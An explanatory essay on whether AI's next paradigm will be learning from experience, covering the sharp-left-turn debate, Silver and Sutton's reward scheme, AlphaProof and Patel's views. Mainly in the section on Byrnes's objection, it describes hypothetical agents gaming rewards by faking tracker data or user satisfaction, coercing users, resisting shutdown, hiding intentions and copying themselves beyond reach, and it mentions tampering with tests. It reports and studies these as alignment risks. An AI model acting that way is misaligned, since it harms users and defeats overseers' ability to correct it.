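# Expectations that AI's next paradigm will be learning from experience

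## Why it matters when AI systems begin to learn on their own

Most AI systems stop learning once they are released. In 2025 several prominent AI researchers and laboratory leaders said that the next large advance would come from systems that keep learning from their own experience. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two specialists in learning by trial and error, argued this at length that year. Some writers on AI risk think the most dangerous moment in AI development will come at about the same time, when AI systems begin to work out new things indefinitely, in any subject, with nobody directing them. If both groups are right, estimating when the technical advance will happen would also help estimate when the danger will be greatest.

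### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, made up of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing, and a training program uses its errors to adjust the weights so that later predictions improve slightly. Anything the model learns about chemistry or French is stored in those weights.

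Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers therefore follow it with post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some process scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check (a verifiable reward), such as whether software passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after pretraining, though more computing power for pretraining still helps.

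Then the developers freeze the weights and release the model. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from Transformer, points out. The model does respond to what the user writes, because the conversation is part of its context, the text it is processing at that moment. It can even pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. By early 2026, some models could take in one to two million tokens (word fragments) at a time, and two million is about 25 novels. But each new conversation starts with an empty context and the same weights, so an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has to start from scratch even on a difficult request it handled the day before. Tablan (2026) complains in *Learning on the Job* that agents waste nearly all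 their opportunities to learn for this reason.

Many products work around the problem with memory files, which are notes that the system saves and rereads later. If Claude appears to remember a user, it is because the product stored text in a database and put it back into the context.

One worry about letting a model's weights change is that users could vandalize it, for example by teaching it to be racist. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new material tends to lose what it knew before. Researchers saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still disagree about how serious it is in large ones. Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's essay from 2026, argues instead that size and pretraining both reduce forgetting. It also makes the good practical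 point that developers already train models in several very different stages, and this procedure would fail if each stage wiped out the one before.

### Continual learning and experiential learning

Continual learning means lasting change in an AI system during use, so that what it learns in one task helps in later ones without destroying older skills. This leaves open where in the system the change happens. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that proposes a test of the ability, gives a formal definition that covers the possibilities. At stage *n* a learner has weights $\theta_n$, some stored state $s_n$ outside the weights (notes, for instance) and new experience $e_n$. An update rule $U_n$ turns these into the weights and state for the next stage:

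$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1})$$

For a frozen model the rule becomes $U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. The weights don't change, so all the learning has to go into the notes. By this definition an agent with good memory files is a continual learner. Transformer uses a stricter definition, under which only changes to the weights count as learning. It compares a model with a memory file to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

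An experiential learner learns mainly from data it generates itself, by acting and observing the results, rather than from what people have written. A system can learn this way without learning continually, and it can learn continually without learning this way. Suppose a chess program learns by playing millions of games against itself, and its makers then stop training it and sell it. It learned from experience, but it doesn't improve after release. Now suppose the program never plays against itself, and its makers instead train it every week after release on newly published grandmaster games. If it improves each week while keeping what it knew, it is learning continually, but from other people's experience.

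### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called this danger the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*. He guessed that some team would eventually build a system that generalised far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers want it to pursue, would fail to generalise along with its abilities. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and it produced creatures that liked food and sex. When their descendants came to understand genes, they still did not eat and mate for the sake of their genes, and they even invented condoms. Soares argued that many kinds of training lead to the same ways of thinking accurately,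 while nothing of similar strength pulls a system's goals towards the ones its makers intended. He thought a sharp left turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, but did not have to, since humans surpassed the other animals without redesigning their own brains.

### What open-ended autonomous learning requires

Soares was rather vague about what would happen to the system's abilities. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, was more definite in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He uses "sharp left turn" for the change from AI systems that lack open-ended autonomous learning to systems that have it. This is a change in what AI systems can do, whereas Soares used the phrase for a hypothesis about what happens to their alignment when their abilities increase rapidly.

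Byrnes suggests that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They would learn it without new data, just by thinking for longer, and there is no obvious point at which they would have to stop.

Byrnes breaks this kind of progress into three ingredients. Generation produces variations, such as mutations in evolution or conjectures in mathematics. Selection keeps the variations that work. Open-ended accumulation builds further variations on the survivors, without limit. Byrnes grants that an AI that only generates is still useful if a person supplies the other two. Without that person, the result can be nonsense, such as the flood of misleading AI-made pictures in search results.

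Selection can rely on outside evidence or on internal discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what one already knows. Evolution relies only on outside evidence, which is whether the animal survives. Mathematics can use either. Proof assistants such as Lean can check formal proofs with complete reliability, so an AI system can search for proofs, submit them to Lean and train on the ones that pass, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does. Human mathematicians built their subject without such software, relying on discernment that itself improved with years of thought.

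Byrnes cares about this difference because most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify a military strategy, a legal argument or a business plan, and a system that needs a checker can teach itself only in subjects where someone has built one. Some skill does transfer, since models trained on problems with known answers also improved on new technical problems, although Byrnes had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

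A cynic might answer that humans also make no progress in subjects without outside evidence, with moral philosophy as the usual example. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it far too strong. Most human progress mixes the two kinds of selection, and he compares evidence to the fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Someone has to decide which experiments are worth running, and in every science some people get much more lasting knowledge than others from the same amount of measurement.

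Chatbots can often give a decent answer when asked whether an idea is plausible, and Byrnes did not claim that language models lacked discernment. He thought the public models of January 2025 lacked selection that accumulates. A person who sees that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community deletes refuted ideas from its textbooks. A model could do something similar only within one context window, or when its developers trained it again. Byrnes considers the context window a much poorer place to accumulate knowledge than the weights, a view he defended again in 2026 in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*.

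Part of the mathematical contrast is now out of date. Byrnes wrote that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reproduced OpenAI's account of how an internal version of Astra solved the ten problems, using text generation worth roughly $2,000 at the prices of another OpenAI model. Astra first found the arguments, then people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the formal versions came last. So a language model can now get a long way in mathematics on something like discernment, though verifiable rewards may well have sharpened that discernment during training. But a frozen model does not accumulate what it works out. It can solve ten problems and be no better prepared for an eleventh, unless somebody puts the solutions into its context or into the next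 round of training.

### Why bigger models and automated research are different

In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes insisted that autonomous learning differs from two more familiar accounts of how AI will advance, in which developers build larger models or AI systems take over the research that makes models better. People today have basically the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, yet in that time humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and no outside being supplied them with larger brains or better training data. Language models, by contrast, improve from year to year because humans give them more layers, more data and new training methods. The human equivalent of AI systems building better AI systems would be early people breeding cleverer children, which is not how humans got to nuclear weapons.

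If this is right, forecasting becomes harder. Computing power and benchmark scores mostly reflect what developers have put into their models, and they can rise for years while the models remain unable to improve by themselves. Gains on these measures could still lead to self-improvement, because an AI system that does AI research might discover the method that models lack.

Byrnes allows that the transition could happen in one training run, if somebody starts again from random weights with a better learning algorithm and this time the system keeps improving. He would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps a couple of years long, and expects it to need training methods beyond those in wide use when he wrote. He takes little comfort from the extra time because he expects people to squander it.

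### Whether alignment would keep up

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had already criticized the comparison with evolution. He attributes the human leap to culture, which preserved what individuals learned. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, during which evolution makes one. In most animals, death erases all that learning. Once human culture passed on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar untapped source of progress, because they already spend their computing power on large training runs and keep the results.

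Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope explains how ideas pass between minds and says too little about how anyone selects the good ones and builds on them. Both think humans leapt ahead because their knowledge began to accumulate, but they disagree about whether AI systems have already gone through an equivalent change.

Pope also expected alignment to survive sudden gains in ability. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and predicted that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. He did not test this prediction, and all eleven advances were changes engineers made to models from outside, such as more efficient arithmetic or better choices of model size. Pope was less comfortable with AI systems that keep refining their own training data, which looks a good deal like learning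 from experience. He called this the riskier route to a rapid jump in ability because strange feedback loops could carry a system away from human values. He still thought the risk was manageable, because training a model to act in some way mostly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argued that an AI's values will likely generalise further than its abilities because judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the part that scores outcomes is often a small addition to a much larger model, and it works. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, whereas a system that is unsure how to achieve something has to explore. The best example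 comes from Byrnes, who has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had absorbed that preference could apply it to plans far beyond its teachers' abilities. Millidge cautioned that a powerful system optimising directly against a weaker scorer may find the scorer's blind spots, and he admitted that he does not completely understand how developers would instil values in such a system in the first place.

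Byrnes replies that the argument depends on the AI being motivated by human preferences and staying that way. A system that loops through generation, selection and accumulation keeps acquiring new concepts and options, and a motive that was reliable among the old ones may not be reliable among the new. Experiments and logic will expose its false beliefs in any subject, but not a drift in its values. He imagines a designer named Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago with sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, and tested them in Africa. When she returns in 2025, she is astonished to find ice cream and people exploring video-game worlds from indoors, even though humans still have all the drives she gave them. Two other writers, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think she should be fairly pleased, since humans have not died out and most still want children.

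Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, but AI developers can test, inspect and supervise theirs. Byrnes calls this an important objection, though he thinks people are involved today largely because models cannot yet do the selecting and accumulating themselves. He thinks good motives are neither sure to last without constant supervision nor doomed to fail, but he leans towards pessimism overall.

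More recent work casts some doubt on the optimists' confidence that alignment generalises well. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations but does much less for aligned behaviour. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents meant to make it more or less aligned. The effect showed up in tests close to the training material but largely vanished in more realistic chat and agent tests. The experiment covered one model and one method, and OpenAI calls the results early. The model was also not learning open-endedly, and Byrnes maintains that no observation of systems from before the transition can settle what happens after it.

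If Pope and Millidge are right, the date of the transition matters about as much as the date of any other large gain in ability. Developers would still have to rethink their safety tests. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi remarked at Davos in January 2026 that tests run before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. If Byrnes is right, researchers would have to find a way to keep an AI's motives steady through endless new ideas before the transition, with only limited help from AI. He finds it plausible that AI tools could make alignment researchers perhaps 50 per cent more productive, but he expects that only systems that have already gone through the transition would deliver the tenfold gains others hope for.

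## Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton made their case in April 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book. Sutton has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Silver, his former doctoral student, led the work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton's short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that people keep trying to build their own intuitions into AI, but systems that learn for themselves with huge amounts of computing power keep doing better. The 2025 chapter applies much the same argument to language models, which learn mostly from what people have written.

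### Why human data would not be enough

Silver and Sutton begin by arguing that in mathematics, programming and science, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system has already been used for training or soon will be. They add that progress from supervised learning alone, in which a model learns to reproduce human examples, is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements. Even if they are right, a shortage of expert writing limits only this kind of training.

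More human data would not solve the problem, in Silver and Sutton's view, because it cannot include theorems and technologies that people have not yet discovered. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses and testing them, while a system that only imitated people would keep their mistakes. This argument is good for physics but weaker for mathematics, where Byrnes's locked-up mathematicians could make progress with pens and paper. A model that has read every subject might also connect facts that no single specialist knows. Silver and Sutton hedge their claim, writing that imitation by itself "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics.

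Silver and Sutton argue that an improving model would soon learn all it could from any fixed method of generating its own training data. The data has to get better as the model does, which happens when the model learns from experience. For example, when a chess program that plays against itself improves, so does its opponent. Sutton has since become blunter about synthetic data. He has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience, and calls synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

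AI systems have learned from experience before. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, and it found strategies that changed how people play both games. But it learned in simulated worlds with one exact measure of success. Language models could do far more kinds of tasks, so researchers largely dropped the older approach. Silver and Sutton think that, as a result, the field lost systems that discover things for themselves. They want agents that combine the breadth of a language model with AlphaZero's ability to discover.

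### What an experiential agent would be like

Such an agent would have a stream of experience lasting months or years. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep, exercise and eating over many months and adjust its advice as it went. It could also accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, which a chatbot that optimizes only its current answer has no reason to do. Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that adaptation "may happen by any means", and give in-context learning as an example. Even a model whose weights never change could presumably qualify if it had good memory files, which makes the prediction easier to fulfil.

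The agent would also act and observe in ways other than exchanging text with a person. It could operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard a person uses, run code, monitor environmental sensors or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. By early 2025 several companies had prototypes that operated computers, and Silver and Sutton saw these as a sign that the change had started.

An agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. In much of today's training, an expert judges an answer before anybody has acted on it, so the agent cannot learn a strategy that is better than the expert realises. A grounded reward measures what happened afterwards, such as an exam result, the strength of a new material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, rather than judging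 the recipe by reading it.

The last feature concerns thinking. Language models reason in human language, partly because developers trained them on human reasoning. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect agents to discover better ones. They also want agents to have a world model that predicts the results of their actions. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate would change, then correct the model if the prediction was wrong.

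Silver and Sutton call the transition to this era "imminent", and they think today's technology is a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms. Their evidence is that agents can now act in complicated digital environments and that reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. But they also want new methods for exploring the real world, planning over long periods and estimating future reward from a stream of experience that has not ended. These are large, unfinished research problems, and Silver and Sutton give no dates for solving them. By November 2025 Silver was calling the transition "inevitable" in the abstract of a talk, *The Era of Experience*, which is a firmer claim about whether it will happen but not about when. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), an article about his plans.

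### AlphaProof

The chapter's main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean. Silver and Sutton write that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain how AlphaProof works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Lean displays the current state of a proof: the available assumptions and the goals still to prove. AlphaProof proposes a tactic, a small program that advances the proof by a step, and Lean executes or rejects it. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts, which encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. A neural network with 3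 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search program uses these estimates to decide which branches to explore.

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 single steps from human proofs. For the main phase, the researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Google's Gemini model translate them into Lean, often in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these and trained on its successes. The 80 million are problems, whereas Silver and Sutton report 100 million generated proofs, so both numbers could be right.

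The main phase of AlphaProof's training fits Silver and Sutton's account of learning from experience. AlphaProof began the phase at the level of a network that had only imitated people, and it kept getting better at problems it had never seen. But the training still relied on human data. People had written the million original problems, and 10 per cent of each batch of training examples in the main phase came from human proofs.

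AlphaProof can also learn while it works on a hard problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, some easier, and a specialist copy of the network trains on them. Without this training, AlphaProof solved 33.2 per cent of past non-geometry Olympiad problems with two minutes of computing on one chip per problem, and 43.7 per cent with twelve hours. With the training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3 per cent. So AlphaProof's weights change during use, but the training targets particular problems, and AlphaProof stops working on a problem and its variations once it has proved the original.

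At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

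### From proofs to everything else

Lean provides unusually good feedback for learning. It checks proofs quickly and as often as needed, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. More importantly, a valid proof is exactly what the user wants, whereas heart rate, sleep and step counts are at best evidence of what somebody wants from a fitness assistant. Such an assistant also cannot try a million different exercise programmes on the same person, and if the person feels better after a month, the cause may be the programme or something else, such as the weather.

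Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never got from simulations, which they describe as "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", to messy reality. Proving a theorem in Lean is also a closed problem with a precisely defined reward. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that learning from experience can take a system well past imitation where an exact check exists. It is weak evidence that the same method will work in health, education or climate policy, as Silver and Sutton expect. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research mathematics also needs new concepts and some sense of which ones are interesting. OpenAI's Astra has since gone well beyond competition problems, but it did so in mathematics, where proofs can still be checked exactly.

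Even in mathematics, Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If the translation into that statement is wrong, AlphaProof may produce a valid proof of a different problem. Shortly before the Olympiad, the translation system correctly translated 60 per cent of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first try. These errors did little harm during training, because AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems, but they would matter a great deal to somebody who wanted an answer to the original question.

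Software falls in between, because an agent might pass the automatic tests by tampering with them. A commenter on Byrnes's critique of the chapter observed that earlier successes such as AlphaZero came in games, where designers could easily make the reward impossible to cheat. Outside games and proofs, somebody has to choose what to measure, and Silver and Sutton propose a way to do this.

### The two-level reward scheme

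In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Sutton and two colleagues suggested that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence and its associated abilities. The 2025 chapter mentions the idea that even one simple signal might be enough, since a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. But an agent rewarded only for profit is not much use to someone who wants to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a second neural network that converts the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a reward suited to the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback then adjusts how the network combines these signals.

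The simplest version is a weighted sum. Let $h$, $s$ and $p$ be scores from 0 to 10 for heart rate, sleep and steps, with a lower resting heart rate earning a higher $h$. The reward is

$$R_w = w_h h + w_s s + w_p p, \qquad w_h + w_s + w_p = 1$$

These three weights belong to the reward and are separate from the weights of the agent's own network. At the lower level the agent looks for the plan $\pi$ with the highest reward. At the upper level the system looks for the weights that lead to the most satisfied user, where $U$ is the satisfaction the user reports:

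$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} R_w(\pi), \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w U(\pi_w)$$

Suppose the agent has three plans. The first is a sensible mix of exercise and rest. The second has the user shake the wrist with the tracker while watching television, because the tracker counts each shake as a step. The third has the user lie still in bed for ten hours, which the tracker records as sleep. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the weights are in the order heart rate, sleep, steps.

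| Plan | $h$ | $s$ | $p$ | Reward with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | Reward with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible mix | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | **6.2** |
| Shaking the tracker | 4 | 6 | 10 | **7.4** | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Lying still | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5.0 | **6.6** | 5.6 |

With the first set of weights, shaking the tracker wins by 7.4 to 6.2. The user soon notices that their fitness isn't improving and reports low satisfaction, so the upper level cuts the weight on steps from 0.5 to 0.2. Lying still then wins narrowly. The user complains again, and the upper level moves weight from sleep to heart rate, the signal that is hardest to fake in this example. The sensible plan now wins. Two complaints have corrected an agent that otherwise learned by itself, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a little human data could support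 a lot of autonomous learning.

The user first had to put up with two bad plans and notice that they were bad. That is tolerable in a fitness app, but it would be less tolerable if the first bad plan had irreversible effects.

### The risks and safeguards that Silver and Sutton describe

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. They mention job losses, and they say that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent pursues long-term goals on its own, so such an agent needs to earn a great deal of trust. An agent that no longer thinks in human ways may also be harder to understand.

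Silver and Sutton think learning from experience would also bring some protection. A fixed system can become badly suited to a changed world, whereas an agent that keeps learning could adapt to a pandemic or work around broken hardware. It could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and stop. But an agent that can work around broken hardware might also be able to work around an off switch, so whether this ability protects people depends on what the agent is trying to do.

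They also expect people to correct a bad reward step by step, as in the fitness example. They illustrate this with the old thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into them. Under their scheme, the reward would change in response to signs of human concern before the AI used up all of the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them, and they admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

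The third safeguard is time. A drug trial takes time even if an AI designed the drug, so the need for real-world experience may put a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. This is plausible for medicine, but much less so for subjects in which an agent can get its experience inside a computer, which are also the subjects where learning from experience has worked best. AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days, which is roughly 219 years on one chip but only 20 days on 4,000 chips. AI research consists largely of writing and running software, so the brake may be weakest on the work that would improve AI itself. Silver and Sutton also expect science agents to run simulations, which would reduce the number of slow experiments the agents need.

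### Byrnes's objection

Later that April, Byrnes published a long reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from agents that learn by reinforcement, but strongly disagrees with their sketch of how to make such agents do what people want.

He starts with the fitness example and imagines a far more capable agent. It could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise forever under threat of death, and by preventing the user from turning it off. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. An agent meant to help someone pass a Spanish exam in five years could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner. Adding the user's happiness to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could force the user to report being happy.

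Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that the upper level would correct all this. He pictures their scheme as choosing among rewards built from 100 signals, and he calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every available reward leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them is useless. The fitness table could include a fourth plan, in which the agent takes the tracker and feeds it false data to score 10 on all three signals. Because the weights add up to 1, this plan would earn a reward of 10 whatever the weights are, and the sensible mix could never beat it. The upper level would need a new signal that exposes the fraud, and the agent would then have a reason to fake that one too. If the agent can also fake the user's satisfaction, the upper level gets no feedback that anything needs correcting.

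A reward function without loopholes might still not produce the intended motives. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, called a value function, and in unfamiliar situations the estimate and the reward can disagree. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug. The drug would produce a high reward in the brain, but the person doesn't want to become an addict. Some alcoholics take a medicine, disulfiram, to deter themselves from drinking, which amounts to editing their own reward function. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer who relies on a reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to edit it. Training can correct the value function after the agent carries out a bad plan, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself somewhere its programmers can't reach.

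Developers today deal with such failures by trial and error. If an agent misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes thinks this will keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while, but will fail once an agent can plan well enough to see that its programmers may switch it off, and to hide its intentions until they can't. Byrnes doesn't say how capable an agent would have to be to do this, so the claim is hard to test in advance.

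Byrnes was less worried about the language models of the time. They learned mostly by imitating people, and most people are not secretly indifferent to whether others live or die, so a model that seems nice probably inherited some of that niceness. He thought the reinforcement learning that developers had begun to add was already causing a little more bad behaviour. Silver and Sutton want agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning and learn little from human examples. Byrnes thinks this would remove the main reason to trust today's models, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that makes an agent care about people for their own sake. He thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains evidently contain something like such a function.

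One way to prevent a takeover would be to reward an agent only for short-term results, so that it had no reason to plan one. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a similar method, called MONA. But this approach would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton present as a main advantage of experiential agents. Byrnes reluctantly agrees with them that really powerful AI probably needs long-term goals.

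Silver had been more cautious in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said he did not claim to have the answers and that making such a scheme safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within a day or so, and Byrnes answered him there, but neither seems to have changed his mind much. That September, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI "is exaggerated" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). In December, Byrnes was still asking for more research on the problem in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

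In the comments under Byrnes's critique, the commenter who had mentioned games suggested that cheating on rewards might hold back AI's abilities as well as its safety. An AI trained to do research might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, and developers would then have to solve much of the reward problem before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes replied that developers could withhold the reward until they were sure of the result. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, and a company can check whether an AI has earned it a billion dollars. Withholding rewards this way requires an agent that can learn from rare rewards, which he expects developers to build anyway on the way to human-level AI. He makes an exception for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct and an AI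 could earn its reward by being convincing rather than correct. If he is right, the unsolved reward problem will not delay powerful experiential agents much, and companies could make a lot of money from them before anything went badly wrong.

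## What researchers and laboratory leaders said was missing

Silver and Sutton described agents that mostly did not exist yet. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from trying to use existing language models for ordinary work. He then asked several of the field's best-known people about the problem. They disagreed about whether it called for a new kind of system, an addition to language models, or more of what the laboratories were already doing.

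### Patel and his editors

By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools based on language models to help produce his show. He wanted them to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays a passage at a time. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten and kept paying people to do the work.

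Patel's editors were worth the money because they improved. They noticed what the audience liked and what excited him, and nobody had to design a training course for each part of the job. A language model may do better on its first day than an average new employee, but six months later it will not have improved. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. No notes would ever be good enough, and Patel thinks rewriting a model's instructions has the same problem.

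Models do learn a little within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he replaced them and told it they were bad, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Saving a summary didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses long sessions into summaries, and it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the job is text.

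Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped that June, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. But Patel expected a huge jump in the value of AI once models could learn on the job. Copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought this might amount to superintelligence even without further improvement in the algorithms. Such a system would learn from work that people gave it, which is less than Byrnes means by open-ended autonomous learning, but it would accumulate knowledge in almost every field.

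*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an argument based on how the laboratories spent their money. They were buying training environments in which models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this practice is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. This argument is hasty, because a company that expected the breakthrough in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime. Patel himself also accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once rather than separately for each customer.

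Patel is more convincing about tasks too small to be worth a training run. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and would soon have another small task of its own. Patel thinks most jobs consist largely of such tasks.

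By then Patel also expected the change to be more gradual. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and developers have improved since. He expected one laboratory to make a start, the others to work out how and copy it, and human-level learning on the job to come years later. He also expected diminishing returns from pooling what copies of a model learned. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said that solving continual learning would be "game, set, match". Patel agreed that it would be if a finished solution appeared suddenly, but he did not expect that.

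### Sutton's case for starting again

Sutton thinks language models themselves are the mistake. He debated this with Patel in September 2025, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* ("RL" is reinforcement learning). Patel repeatedly suggested that a model could first learn from text and then use that knowledge as a starting point for learning from experience, but Sutton rejected the idea each time.

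Sutton argued that a system that learns during its normal life needs some way to tell, as it goes, whether it did the right thing. An agent trained by reinforcement can use its reward, and an agent that predicts what will happen next can compare its prediction with what happens. But a model trained to continue human text has only the words a person happened to write, and it has no goal that would make one continuation right and another wrong. Sutton therefore denied that text gives a model any prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is a first guess at some truth, and the model has no truth to check its guesses against.

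Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model will not be surprised by a different reply, meaning that nothing in it will change. He would not count a change confined to the context. Patel then said that language models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that such a model surely had the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton agreed that it could have a goal in mathematics, but he thought mathematics was a special case because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned by acting.

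This concession is bigger than Sutton made it sound. If later training can give a language model a goal in one subject, then the missing goal is a fault of the first stage of training, not of language models as such. His remaining claim is that human knowledge is a bad place to start, which he bases on the history behind "The Bitter Lesson". He said that starting there isn't bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that researchers become too attached to the human knowledge.

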